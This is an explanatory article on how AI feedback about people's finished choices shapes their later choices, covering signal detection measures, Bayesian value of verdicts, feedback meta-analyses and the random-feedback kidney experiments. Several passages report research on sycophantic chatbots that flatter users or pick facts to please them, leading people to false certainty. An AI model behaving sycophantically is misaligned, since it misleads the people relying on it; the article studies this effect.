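# How AI feedback on people's decisions changes their later decisions, and how to tell learning from suggestion

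## What AI decision feedback is and why it may not teach

AI decision feedback is an artificial intelligence (AI) system's assessment of a choice a person has already made, or of the person who made it. Examples include a chess program grading the moves of a finished game and a chatbot telling someone whether they treated a friend fairly. Researchers study how this feedback affects people's later choices, and whether people get better at choosing or merely adopt the AI's opinion.

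Suppose a medical student calls an X-ray of a wrist normal, and a program marks her answer wrong and reports a fracture. A few images later she sees a similar wrist and answers "fracture". She may have learned to see a faint line in the bone that she had overlooked before. Or she may only have become readier to answer "fracture", in which case she will start reporting fractures in healthy wrists too. Or she may be looking harder because the program is scoring her. The program may even have been wrong about the first wrist. We can't tell from her second answer alone which of these are true.

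To tell whether a person reading X-rays has learned from an AI program or was only following its suggestions, someone would have to switch the program off, show her new X-rays and compare her answers with what was really in the bones. In an unaided test like this, a person decides new cases after the AI is removed.

This kind of feedback is already common. On the chess site Lichess, an engine reviews a player's finished game and labels the weak moves. In diagnostic training, Cabitza and Vicente gave 289 medical students a simulated task and told one group after each case whether the students and the AI had been right. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reanalyses their data. Teachers are interested because AI can produce detailed comments faster and for more students than they can, according to *The Future of Feedback* (Meyer, Köller and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a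 workshop of 50 feedback researchers. People also describe quarrels and career moves to chatbots, which tend to respond with approval.

### Feedback, advice and outcomes

Advice is an AI's recommendation that reaches the person before their final choice on the same case. If the program had flagged the fracture before the student answered, she could have copied it, and her correct answer would have been evidence of the program's skill rather than hers. Feedback comes after the choice, so it can affect only later cases. It might teach the person, and it might also keep influencing their choices when the AI is no longer available. The same remark can be both feedback and advice. For example, a comment on yesterday's chess opening becomes advice when the same position comes up again.

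A forecast of what someone is about to choose can also affect the choice, though it is neither advice nor feedback. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,305 people in which AI predictions of their behaviour changed how they reasoned and led some to give up a guaranteed reward.

Some feedback describes the person who made the decision rather than the decision itself. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two patients should receive a donor kidney. They told some participants that an AI model had concluded "you care a lot about the life expectancy of the patients", but they had assigned these statements at random, without using an AI. They chose statements about values because earlier psychological research suggested that people act partly on their idea of who they are. Even when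 such a statement is true, it gives no information about which patient should get the kidney, whereas the student's "wrong, fracture" at least concerns something in the X-ray.

The program's feedback is only its judgment, and the real outcome may be different. If the student never hears what the surgeon found, she can't check whether the program was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) makes the same distinction between experiments in which people see only the AI's choice and experiments in which they also find out what was correct. In the second kind, people can learn over many trials how good the AI is and how good they are themselves. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when experimenters withheld feedback after each conversation with an AI assistant, participants did not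 systematically change how much they relied on it.

An AI's verdicts can also be biased, noisy or random. Biased feedback errs consistently in one direction, as when a program reports too many fractures. Noisy feedback errs in both directions but is right on average. Random feedback, like the statements about kidneys, is unrelated to what the person did. Sycophancy, an AI's tendency to approve of what the user did or believes regardless of merit, is a bias in the user's favour.

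### Choices with an answer key and choices without one

An answer key is an independent record of which choices were right. Researchers can use it to score both the person and the AI. For the wrists, it might be a later scan. The record has to be independent because scoring the student against the program's own answers makes the program right by definition. Any change in her answers towards the program's would then look like improvement, even if the program was wrong.

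Chan and colleagues' kidney task has no answer key. In the pairs they analysed, one patient could expect to live longer and the other supported more children. The researchers could measure how often a participant favoured the longer life and whether that percentage changed, but there is no correct percentage. One could score participants against the national policy that governs real kidney allocation in the United States, but the score would measure only how well they followed the policy. It would not measure whether the policy weighs lives properly, which is the question the participants were answering.

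When a task has no answer key, researchers use substitute measures, which can mislead. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) covers tasks with and without a key. On the objective tasks, people who had talked to a chatbot made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller than people who had not, a modest improvement. On the subjective tasks, the paper measures how certain people felt and treats greater certainty as better decision making. That reading is generous, because a chatbot that agrees with its users could make them more certain of a bad decision as easily as of a good one.

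Many choices fall in between. For example, experts can judge a doctor's decision to order a scan against guidelines, but the guidelines may not fit that patient.

### Three ways a later choice can change

The first possibility is learning. Feedback is a learning signal if it both depends on whether the person's choice was right and makes the person more accurate on new cases.

The second is suggestion, where later choices shift towards the feedback, whether or not it is true. Suppose the student reads 100 new X-rays without the program, 50 of them with a fracture. The made-up numbers below show her results before any feedback and two possible results after it.

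| | Fractures she catches (of 50) | Healthy wrists she calls fractured (of 50) | Correct answers (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 30 | 10 | 70 |
| After, with a sharper eye | 40 | 10 | 80 |
| After, only readier to answer "fracture" | 40 | 20 | 70 |

She catches ten more fractures in both later rows, but she is better at telling a broken wrist from a sound one only in the middle row. Psychologists call that ability sensitivity and write it d′. In the bottom row her sensitivity is unchanged, but her criterion, written c, has shifted. The criterion is how readily she gives one answer rather than the other, whatever the case. A test made up entirely of fractured wrists could not distinguish the two rows. In the data from the 289 medical students, the unaided test of a hidden diagnostic rule had the same problem, because "positive" was the right answer to all 30 cases. *What Human-AI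 Interaction Leaves Behind* points out that a higher score there could come from seeing the hidden cue or from saying "positive" more readily.

A moved criterion can even raise accuracy. If 80 of the 100 wrists were broken, the student in the bottom row would go from 64 correct answers to 76 without getting any better at telling broken wrists from unbroken ones. Whether this is learning depends on what she would have done had the program been wrong. If false verdicts would have made her as ready to say "fracture" as the true ones did, the change is suggestion, and she improved only because the program happened to be accurate.

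The third way needs no content in the feedback. People improve with practice, pay closer attention when they know they are being graded, and try harder or give up depending on how they think they are doing. *Feedback Valence Affects Auditory Perceptual Learning Independently of Feedback Probability* (Amitay, Moore and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which listeners heard three identical tones on each of 600 trials and had to pick the odd one out. A computer gave success or failure messages at random, so the messages could not teach the listeners anything about pitch. Yet those who received a success message on a random tenth of the trials were reliably better afterwards at telling apart tones that did differ. The three groups on other schedules showed no reliable gain. The experiment had no group that trained without feedback, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from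 listening alone. But all four groups heard the same tones, and the difference between them probably comes from how the messages affected people's motivation.

This result suggests that an unaided test alone is not enough to show that people learned from feedback. The listeners who improved had become better at hearing real differences in pitch, but the feedback had not taught them. Evidence of learning from feedback therefore requires both better performance on new cases and feedback that depended on whether the choices were right.

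Believing that an AI is involved can be enough to change performance too. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, had 64 people identify letters shown for a twentieth of a second. The researchers said that an AI was adapting the pace of the task to each person's stress in half of the trials, but there was no AI. Participants did somewhat better on those trials, even in the group told beforehand that the system made performance worse. In a statistical model of their response times, the advantage came from taking in information faster. False praise may work in a similar way. *Well Done! Effects of Positive Feedback on Perceived Self-Efficacy, Flow and Performance* cites studies in which people performed better after being falsely told that they had beaten others.

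### How often feedback helps

Psychologists were studying feedback long before AI could give any. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), by Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi, is a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) of 607 comparisons between people who received feedback on a task and people who did not. Feedback improved performance on average, but lowered it in more than a third of the comparisons. The average gain was about 0.4 standard deviations (later papers quote 0.38 or 0.40), which puts the average person with feedback ahead of roughly two thirds of those without. The harmful cases contradicted what most psychologists had taken for granted for much of the twentieth century, that feedback works.

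In *Feedback Interventions*, a short later account of the work, Kluger and DeNisi report no difference, on average, between the effects of telling people they had succeeded and telling them they had failed. They argue that the more feedback shifts a person's attention from the task to the self, the greater the risk of harm, because worrying about oneself leaves less thought for the task. Praise and harsh criticism both had weaker effects than feedback without such cues. Feedback also helped more when the task was simple or familiar, so the people who most needed it tended to gain least. If they are right, telling people "you care most about X" is an unpromising way to improve their decisions. However, Kluger and DeNisi were explaining performance and motivation, and explicitly left learning aside.

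A newer meta-analysis, *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020), reports more positive results. It pooled 994 effects from 435 studies in education and found an average effect of 0.48 standard deviations after removing some implausibly large results. Only 17% of the effects were negative, about half of Kluger and DeNisi's share, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the studies differ in setting. Some of the more positive result also comes from weaker study designs. The average was 0.63 in studies that only tested the same students before and after feedback, and 0.42 in studies with a control group. A before-and-after study has no group that went without feedback, so its estimate also includes the effects of practice and everything else that happened between the tests.

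Wisniewski and colleagues' most useful finding for AI is that the effect of feedback varied with what it contained. Rewards and punishments had an average effect of 0.24, while corrections, which typically tell students whether they were right and what the answer was, averaged 0.46. Feedback that also helped students understand and manage their own work averaged 0.99, though from only 42 effects. A bare verdict from a program contains much less than that last kind of feedback. Still, participants in Meyer and colleagues' workshop reached no consensus on what makes feedback effective, and some warned against relying too heavily on meta-analyses.

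There is less evidence on feedback from AI. Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?*, combined 41 studies with 4,813 students and found no significant difference in performance between students who had AI feedback and those who had human feedback. The estimate favoured AI by 0.25 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.60. Because this interval includes both a sizeable advantage and a slight disadvantage for AI, the result does not establish that the two are equally good. The comparison also does not show whether either group learned from the content of the feedback.

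Outside the classroom, the largest body of trials concerns doctors and other health professionals who receive reports on their own work. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, a review of 292 randomised studies up to June 2020, found a median improvement in desired practice of 2.7 percentage points, but at least a quarter of the results showed no improvement or a decline. The weighted average improvement was 6.2 points. "Desired practice" means following a professional standard, so doctors can score better by following the standard more often without getting better at judging patients.

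Giving doctors reports on how often they order scans reduces the number they order, but it is much less clear whether they get better at choosing which patients to scan. Badejo, Saleeb and colleagues (2024), in *Audit and feedback to change diagnostic image ordering practices*, pooled randomised trials and found that feedback cut orders by 1.5 per 1,000 patients, from about 31. The share of appropriate orders rose by about 3 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 1.5 points to a rise of 7.7. Fewer trials measured appropriateness, and they were much smaller, so they could have missed a real improvement. The doctors ordered fewer scans, just as the student in the bottom row of the table reported more fractures, but neither change is enough to show better judgement.

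## Theory: what feedback must contain before anyone can learn from it

An AI's verdict on a choice is informative only if right and wrong choices receive that verdict at different rates. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much the verdict should change the probability that the choice was right.

### What a verdict is worth

Suppose the medical student reading wrist X-rays gets 60% of them right. The program marks 90% of her right answers "right", but it also marks 20% of her wrong answers "right". Out of 100 answers, 54 of the 60 right ones and 8 of the 40 wrong ones get the verdict "right". That makes 62 approving verdicts, of which 54 are true, or about 87%. The other 38 answers get the verdict "wrong", although 6 of them, about 16%, were right after all. In symbols, where the bar means "given":

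P(she was right | verdict "right") = (0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) ≈ 0.87

Before any verdict, she should think each answer has a 60% chance of being right. A verdict of "right" should raise that to about 87%, and "wrong" should lower it to about 16%.

A flattering program might mark 95% of her answers "right" whether they are or not. It would approve 57 of her 60 right answers and 38 of her 40 wrong ones. Of the 95 answers it approved, 57 would be right, which is 60%, the same as her overall share of right answers. Of the 5 it marked "wrong", 3 would be right, which is also 60%, so she couldn't learn from either mark whether an answer was right.

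Statisticians call the two rates, 90% and 20%, likelihoods. A likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* calls the term unfortunate because people easily mistake it for the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Dividing 90% by 20% gives 4.5, so a verdict of "right" multiplies the odds that she was right by 4.5, from 1.5 to 1 up to 6.75 to 1. For the flattering program the ratio is 1, so the odds don't change. Doctors use the same ratio to judge diagnostic tests, and *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* explains that a test with a ratio of 1 is uninformative.

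A program can be accurate without being informative. If a specialist reads 95% of wrist X-rays correctly, a program that approved all her answers would be right 95% of the time but give her no information. A program that correctly judged only 80% of her right answers and 80% of her wrong ones would be less accurate. But when it marked an answer "wrong", the chance that she had made a mistake would rise from 5% to about 17%, which is a good reason to look at the X-ray again.

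The student also has to know roughly what the program's rates are. If she thinks she has the discerning program but has the flattering one, she will feel 87% sure after nearly every answer but be right only 60% of the time.

### Feedback that follows the person's own opinion

A sycophantic chatbot is worse than the flattering program in one respect, because the evidence it offers depends on what the user already thinks. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) proves that such evidence makes people more confident without bringing them any closer to the truth, even if they reason perfectly from what they see.

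A made-up case shows how the proof works. A hundred people are weighing two explanations, A and B, and each gives A a 60% chance. Sixty suggest A to the chatbot and forty suggest B, and the chatbot then gives each person examples typical of the explanation they suggested. They treat the examples as an impartial sample, so after enough rounds sixty people are almost certain of A and forty are almost certain of B. Their average belief in A is still 60%, whichever explanation is true. If the examples had come from the world instead, all hundred would have moved towards the true explanation.

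Batista and Griffiths also tried this on 557 people, who had to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was "three even numbers", but many narrower guesses fit, such as "even numbers going up by two". Anyone with that guess who is then shown 8, 10, 12 will feel encouraged, although those numbers fit both the guess and the true rule. A sequence like 2, 8, 14 would refute the guess, because it follows the true rule but doesn't go up by two. Among people who saw even numbers picked without regard to their guess, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who worked with an ordinary chatbot.

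Ensuring that an AI reports only true things does not fully solve the problem. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a chatbot that states only facts but chooses the ones that suit the user. This chatbot could still lead a perfectly rational user to near certainty about something false. Simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be choosing facts to please them were misled less often, but some were still misled.

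### Measuring sensitivity and criterion

Bayes' rule gives the value of a verdict, but not its effect on the student. To measure that effect, researchers need to separate her sensitivity from her criterion, and the standard tool is signal detection theory. The theory assumes that each X-ray gives her an impression of how broken the wrist looks. Fractured wrists look more broken on average, but impressions vary and the two groups overlap. She answers "fracture" whenever the impression is stronger than some cutoff. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two groups' average impressions, and the criterion, c, is how far her cutoff lies from the midpoint between those averages.

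Nobody can observe her impressions, but two percentages are enough to estimate both measures. The hit rate, H, is the share of fractured wrists that she calls fractured. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of healthy wrists that she calls fractured. The formulas, as Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give them, are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

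Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is 0.52, z(85%) is 1.04, and percentages below 50 give negative values. A negative c means she is more inclined to answer "fracture" than "healthy".

Suppose the student starts with a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 30%, and feedback then raises her hit rate to 85% in one of two ways.

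| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Correct answers, if half the wrists are fractured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 | 70% |
| After, with a sharper eye | 85% | 15% | 2.07 | 0 | 85% |
| After, only readier to answer "fracture" | 85% | 50% | 1.04 | −0.52 | 67.5% |

Her sensitivity doubles if her false-alarm rate falls to 15%, but it hardly changes if the rate rises to 50%, because then only her cutoff has moved.

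The last column shows why the percentage of correct answers is a poor substitute for d′. In the bottom row, the percentage drops from 70% to 67.5%, though she can tell the two kinds of wrist apart about as well as before. The percentage can differ much more than this between people with similar d′. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, one person has 84% hits and 16% false alarms, and another has 98% hits and 50% false alarms. They score 84% and 74% correct, yet both have a d′ of about 2.0.

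Radiologists ran into this problem long before AI. In 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America pointed out that radiologists sometimes disagreed about the same X-ray. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the disagreement seemed mysterious until researchers discovered that it arose partly because radiologists used different criteria, with some needing less evidence than others before reporting an abnormality.

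Feedback can change sensitivity (d′) and the criterion at once. *Diagnostics and Training of Affordance Perception in Healthy Young Adults* describes people judging what was within their reach, who at first answered "reachable" too readily. In the ten people who received feedback, d′ rose and the average criterion moved from −0.42 to −0.09, close to neutral, while the criterion stayed at about −0.6 in people without feedback. The groups were small and the change in criterion was only a trend, but it was in the right direction. The change would count as suggestion only if false feedback had moved the criterion just as easily.

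The formulas separate d′ from the criterion, c, only if the impressions from both groups follow bell curves of the same width. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal widths particularly doubtful, and researchers cannot test them from yes-or-no answers. If the widths differ, a shift in c alone can make d′ appear to change, so a small gain in d′ alongside a large shift in c is weak evidence of learning. Researchers can check whether the widths are equal by asking people how sure they are of each answer. They can also avoid the criterion by showing people a broken wrist and an intact one and asking which is broken.

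### Why bias does more lasting damage than noise

Two AIs can be equally inaccurate and still have very different effects on the people who learn from them. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports an experiment on judging moving dots that used two such algorithms. The biased algorithm's estimates were too high by 25 percentage points on average. The noisy algorithm's were randomly too high or too low, with a standard deviation of about 30 points. The average size of the error was about 25 points for both.

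The difference appears over many cases, because random errors in opposite directions cancel. The typical error of the average is the typical error on a single case, 30 points, divided by the square root of the number of cases. It is about 5.5 points after 30 cases and 3 points after 100. The biased algorithm's average error stays at 25 points no matter how many cases there are.

Averaging helps a person discover something that stays the same from case to case, such as a habit of guessing too low. But it doesn't make the feedback on any single case more accurate, and that feedback may still be off by 30 points.

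When feedback is a verdict of "right" or "wrong", noise brings the two rates in Bayes' rule closer together. If the student's discerning program reversed 30% of its verdicts at random, it would give the verdict "right" to 66% of her correct answers and 38% of her incorrect ones. That verdict would then raise the probability that her answer was correct from 60% to 72%, instead of to 87%. She could still learn from the feedback, but more slowly. If the program reversed half of its verdicts, both rates would be 50% and the feedback would be random.

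A person who knows about a bias can correct for it, which she can't do with noise. If she knew that every estimate was exactly 25 points too high, she could subtract 25 to get the true answer each time. But she can't discover the bias from the AI's estimates alone. She needs to see the true answer now and then, or to trust her own judgment enough to notice that the estimates are wrong.

### How the same process learns truth and error

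Psychologists often model learning from feedback with a simple error-correction rule, in which a person moves part of the way from their present estimate towards the feedback:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (feedback − old estimate)

The learning rate, α, is the fraction of the gap that the person closes each time. Suppose the true value is 50, the student's first estimate is 40, and α is 0.1. The table shows how her estimate changes when the feedback is accurate (always 50) and when it is biased (always 75).

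| Rounds of feedback | Estimate with accurate feedback | Estimate with biased feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 3 | 42.7 | 49.5 |
| 10 | 46.5 | 62.8 |
| 30 | 49.6 | 73.5 |

She follows the same rule in both columns. The rule includes no check on whether the feedback is true, so she reaches the truth in one case and an error of more than 23 points in the other. This can happen even if she is neither careless nor gullible. Glickman and Sharot make a similar point: if people believe that an AI is better at a task than they are, adopting its bias can be perfectly rational.

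In the row for three rounds, the student with biased feedback is almost exactly right, while the student with accurate feedback is still more than seven points too low. The student with biased feedback had started too low and the AI's bias was upward, so her estimates passed the correct value on their way to 75. Researchers who stopped after three rounds would conclude that the biased AI was the better teacher. To catch the mistake, they would need to run more rounds or include people whose first estimates were too high.

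If the feedback were noisy but centred on 50, her estimate would get close to 50 but never settle there. With α fixed at 0.1 and noise of 30 points, she would keep overreacting to the latest round, and her estimate would keep varying by about 7 points either side of 50. She would do better to give each new round less weight as she gained experience.

The rule is only a model, and real people can also ignore feedback that contradicts what they see. But it shows that a gradual, lasting change in someone's judgement is not evidence that the feedback was accurate, even though such a change looks like learning.

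### A rule for new cases or only a corrected answer

Accurate feedback can also fail to teach. When the program reports a fracture that the student missed, she knows the answer for that wrist but may not work out what in the image should have alerted her. People often confuse how informative the source is with what the person takes away from it, but either can be good when the other is bad.

| | She takes away a rule that works on new wrists | She takes away only an answer for this wrist |
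|---|---|---|
| The verdict depends on whether she was right | She learns from the feedback: she now spots the faint line in other patients | She would get this X-ray right if it came up again, but is no better on others |
| The verdict does not depend on whether she was right | She improves through practice or effort, and the feedback taught her nothing about wrists | She remembers an answer that may be false |

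The listeners who received random success messages improved, even though the messages were uninformative. *Motivation and Intelligence Drive Auditory Perceptual Learning* describes a related experiment with identical tones that added a group trained without feedback. Only the listeners who were told they were correct on 10% of trials improved significantly. Those who were told this on 90% of trials did not, nor did those who got no feedback. Training alone was apparently not enough, and the messages seem to have helped. However, the difference between the groups was only just statistically significant.

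A person can also learn a general rule that is false. If the program keeps reporting fractures where there is only a harmless shadow, the student may start treating such shadows as fractures in every wrist she reads. She has then generalised as well as the student who learned to spot the faint line, and she will repeat the error with new patients.

A bare verdict leaves her to find the rule herself. Suppose the wrist she missed had a faint line, some swelling and an unusual angle. "Wrong, fracture" fits a rule based on any of the three. More cases will help only if the signs sometimes occur separately. If they always appear together during training, she can't learn from the verdicts which one matters, and she will find out only when she sees a swollen wrist that isn't broken. With an explanation that pointed to the line, she could learn the rule without needing such cases, provided the explanation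 was correct.

### When experience teaches

The psychologist Robin Hogarth introduced the terms "kind" and "wicked" to describe whether a learning environment allows people to trust what experience has taught them. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful and connects outcomes directly to people's judgements. In a wicked one, it is poor, misleading or missing. *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) illustrates a wicked environment with a New York doctor of the early twentieth century who was famous for spotting typhoid early. He believed that the tongue showed signs of the disease, so he felt his patients' tongues before making his prediction. The patients did fall ill, because he was carrying typhoid from one to the next on his hands.

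The doctor had plenty of feedback, and all of it confirmed his diagnoses. But his patients would have developed typhoid whether or not they had shown any sign of it when he examined them, so the outcome was as uninformative as the flattering program's 95% approval, even though the illnesses were real. Real outcomes are usually better feedback than an AI's opinion, but they can mislead if the person's own decision helps cause them.

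Hogarth and colleagues define kind and wicked learning environments by comparing the setting where a person learns with the setting where they later use what they learned. The environment is kinder when the two match more closely. Their main example is a manager who learns how well a test predicts job performance. If she hires only people with high scores, she never finds out how the others would have done. If those she hires also get excellent mentors, the mentoring will improve their performance and make the test look better than it is. If the local university lowers its standards without her knowing, her past experience comes from a different pool of applicants than the one she now hires from.

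AI feedback can create the same kind of mismatch. A program that reviewed only the wrists the student had called fractured would correct her false alarms but never show her a fracture she had missed. A student trained on emergency department patients, among whom fractures are common, might report too many fractures in a clinic where they are rare.

In this scheme, a systematic mismatch makes an environment wicked, but random error does not. Hogarth and colleagues accept that prediction can still be harder in a very noisy kind environment than in a mildly wicked one. They warn that a larger sample might not help if part of the mismatch is systematic. The biased algorithm is still 25 points out after 3,000 cases for the same reason.

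A kind environment is necessary for accurate judgement but does not guarantee it, because people can still draw the wrong conclusions from good evidence. People can also build kind environments. After watching the outcomes of a simulated random process one after another, Hogarth and Soyer's participants gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong. A set of practice X-rays with confirmed diagnoses would help the student in much the same way.

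Most experiments on people working with AI have not offered such conditions. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined 74 of them and found that only 10 had a condition that showed participants the correct answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials without practice. None of the 74 deliberately gave this feedback to some participants and not others, so they cannot show how much it helps.

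## Experiments with random feedback: can a baseless assessment change choices?

Random feedback is a good test of whether suggestion happens at all, because it can't teach anyone to choose better. Chan and colleagues gave random feedback to US residents in three online experiments, using the statements about values that the researchers passed off as an AI's conclusions.

### The kidney experiments

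Every question described two 40-year-old patients who needed the same kidney. The transplant would probably work, and the patient who didn't get it could expect to live less than a year. One patient always had a longer life expectancy, and the other had more dependents, meaning children under 18 who relied on the patient for at least half of their support. A participant's score was the percentage of kidneys they gave to the patient with the longer life expectancy.

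In Study 1, 91 people chose between two patients ten times. One patient always had 20 years left to live and no dependents, while the other had four dependents and anywhere from 1 to 19 years left. Each participant then read that, according to an AI model, they cared a lot about either life expectancy or dependents, and chose again between the same ten pairs in a different order. Their scores barely changed, and the tests for a shift towards the assessment gave p-values of 0.30 and 0.54. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

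Chan and colleagues suspected that people had settled on a rule during the first ten choices and then stuck to it. With pairs this simple, a rule such as "the parent, unless they have less than five years" would cover every case. The statement's wording may also have given people little reason to choose differently, since someone can care a lot about life expectancy and still care more about children.

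Chan and colleagues changed both things for the later studies. Participants first rated 14 statements about what should matter in allocating kidneys, such as race. None of the statements mentioned life expectancy, dependents or age. Participants then read that they cared more about life expectancy than about dependents, or the reverse, before making 20 kidney choices. A control group received no assessment. In Study 2, two of the groups also had to say whether they agreed with the assessment before they made their choices. In Study 3, the researchers attributed some of the assessments to a test by "expert psychologists" instead of an AI. The p-values in the table compare each group with the control group of the same study.

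| Study | Supposed source and conclusion | People | Average score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None (control) | 65 | 45 | |
| 2 | AI: life expectancy | 66 | 56 | 0.056 |
| 2 | AI: life expectancy, then "do you agree?" | 60 | 56 | 0.057 |
| 2 | AI: dependents | 64 | 40 | 0.31 |
| 2 | AI: dependents, then "do you agree?" | 67 | 49 | 0.85 |
| 3 | None (control) | 77 | 40 | |
| 3 | AI: life expectancy | 80 | 45 | 0.15 |
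| 3 | AI: dependents | 75 | 42 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Psychologists: life expectancy | 74 | 60 | below 0.001 |
| 3 | Psychologists: dependents | 63 | 42 | 0.75 |

Participants who were told that the AI had concluded they favoured life expectancy chose the longer-lived patient more often than the control group did, by 11 points in Study 2 and 5 points in Study 3. The opposite conclusion had no reliable effect. Three of the four groups that read it made choices that fit it slightly less well than the control group's did.

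Only Study 1 gave people an assessment after they had made their own kidney choices, as AI decision feedback does, and it found no effect. In the other two studies, the assessment came while people were still forming an opinion, so those studies are better evidence of how a label affects someone who is undecided.

### How strong the evidence is

Chan and colleagues conclude that they have "some evidence" that random feedback can influence moral judgements if people think it comes from an AI. The results don't support a much stronger claim. No group with an AI assessment differed from its control group at the usual 5% level. The tests were also one-sided, meaning they tested only for a shift in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value of 0.056 to 0.11. The paper's closing discussion goes further, describing "some directional effect across all three studies",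 which is hard to reconcile with the flat result of Study 1.

The two control groups averaged 45 and 40, although neither received an assessment. Chan and colleagues suggest that this gap may come from the days and hours at which they recruited people. The gap is as large as the AI's apparent effect in Study 3, so the AI may not have caused that effect.

The standard deviations of 10 to 13 points in the paper's table don't fit its p-values. If participants differed from one another by so little, an 11-point gap between groups of about 65 would have a p-value far below 0.001. The averages and spreads reported for smaller subgroups imply a standard deviation of about 36 points. With that figure, the ordinary formulas give p-values close to the published ones. The smaller figures may describe variation among the 20 pairs of patients rather than among participants. The discrepancy matters for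 comparisons with other experiments, because 11 points is nearly one standard deviation by the printed figures and only about 0.3 by the larger one. With a standard deviation of 36 points, the 95% confidence interval for the 11-point gap runs from roughly −1 to 23.

A better test of suggestion would compare the two opposite AI statements with each other, because chance decided who read which. Chan and colleagues do not report that comparison, but their averages allow a rough one. In Study 2, the gap was 16 points among people who went straight on to the choices and 7 points among those who first said whether they agreed. In Study 3, it was 3 points. Pooling these gives a gap of about 8 points, plus or minus about 7, so there may be a small effect. But a favourable comparison is easy to find once the results are in, and this one leaves out Study 1 and depends heavily on a single pair of groups.

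The statement from "expert psychologists" clearly shifted choices, from 40 to 60, although it was just as random. This is the best evidence in the paper that a baseless assessment can change moral choices. Oddly, the same psychologists had no effect when they supposedly found that people favoured dependents. Chan and colleagues suggest that people form an opinion about dependents more easily, because the number never went above four, but they did not test this.

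The result also does not show that people trust psychologists more than AI. The psychologists were described as "expert" and the AI was not, and that word alone might have made the difference. Chan and colleagues also told one group that their answers would help train an AI and the other that their answers would help develop a psychological test.

No group in any of the three studies received a genuine assessment, so the experiments could detect suggestion but not learning. Chan and colleagues propose comparing their random statements with the output of a real model, which would show whether a true description of people's values influences them more than a false one. Even then, without an answer key, nobody could tell whether people's choices had improved.

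### Why people agree with random statements

In Study 2, among people who read that they favoured life expectancy, those who agreed later scored 69 and those who disagreed scored 19. Among people who read that they favoured dependents, those who agreed scored 34 and those who disagreed scored 81. People may have lived up to assessments they accepted and rebelled against those they rejected, but the same pattern could appear if the assessments had no influence. Someone who already favoured life expectancy would agree with the first statement and then choose the longer-lived patient. Because the comparison groups people by their own opinions, given after they read the assessment, it cannot show how the assessment affected their choices. Chan and colleagues urge caution about this comparison.

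The number of people who agreed is more informative. The subgroup figures cover 67 people in each group. In the first group, 49 (73%) agreed that they cared more about life expectancy, and in the second, 46 (69%) agreed that they cared more about dependents. (Elsewhere the paper puts the first group at 60, so one of its numbers is wrong.) People were assigned to the groups at random, so the two groups should have held similar values, yet the statements contradict each other. Because the percentages add up to 142, at least 42% of people would apparently have agreed with whichever statement they were given.

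Psychologists have long known that people accept made-up descriptions of themselves. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) gave his psychology students personality profiles that looked individual but were all identical. He had taken most of the sentences from an astrology book. Dickson and Kelly, in *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment*, recount that the students rated the accuracy of their profiles at 4.3 out of 5 on average, and only five of them gave a rating below 4. The tendency to accept vague, general descriptions as personal ones is now called the Barnum effect.

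Forer explained that a statement true of everyone is useless for telling people apart. For example, all vertebrates have two eyes, so having two eyes doesn't distinguish one vertebrate from another. In Bayes' rule, such a statement has a likelihood ratio of 1. The students had some reason to find their profiles accurate, but they were mistaken to treat that accuracy as evidence that the test had worked. Chan and colleagues' statements were less vague than Forer's, and two opposite ones could not both be true of the same person, so the high rate of agreement is more surprising.

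Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, gave 238 people invented predictions about how they would invest, supposedly from an AI, astrology or a personality test. People who got favourable predictions rated the AI's validity at about 5 on a 7-point scale, and those who got unfavourable ones rated it about 1.2 points lower. Flattery evidently makes a baseless assessment easier to believe. Participants found the AI somewhat more convincing than astrology and about as convincing as the personality test. The experiment measured belief, but not whether anyone went on to invest differently.

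Agudo and Matute (2021), in *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*, measured something closer to a choice. They gave 441 people the same vague personality report, which most considered at least moderately accurate, and then showed them photographs of eight invented politicians. For half of the participants, four arbitrarily chosen faces carried a badge indicating "+90% compatibility" with the participant. People who saw the badges were more willing to vote for those four, by about 0.56 standard deviations, while the other participants had no preference between those four and the other four.

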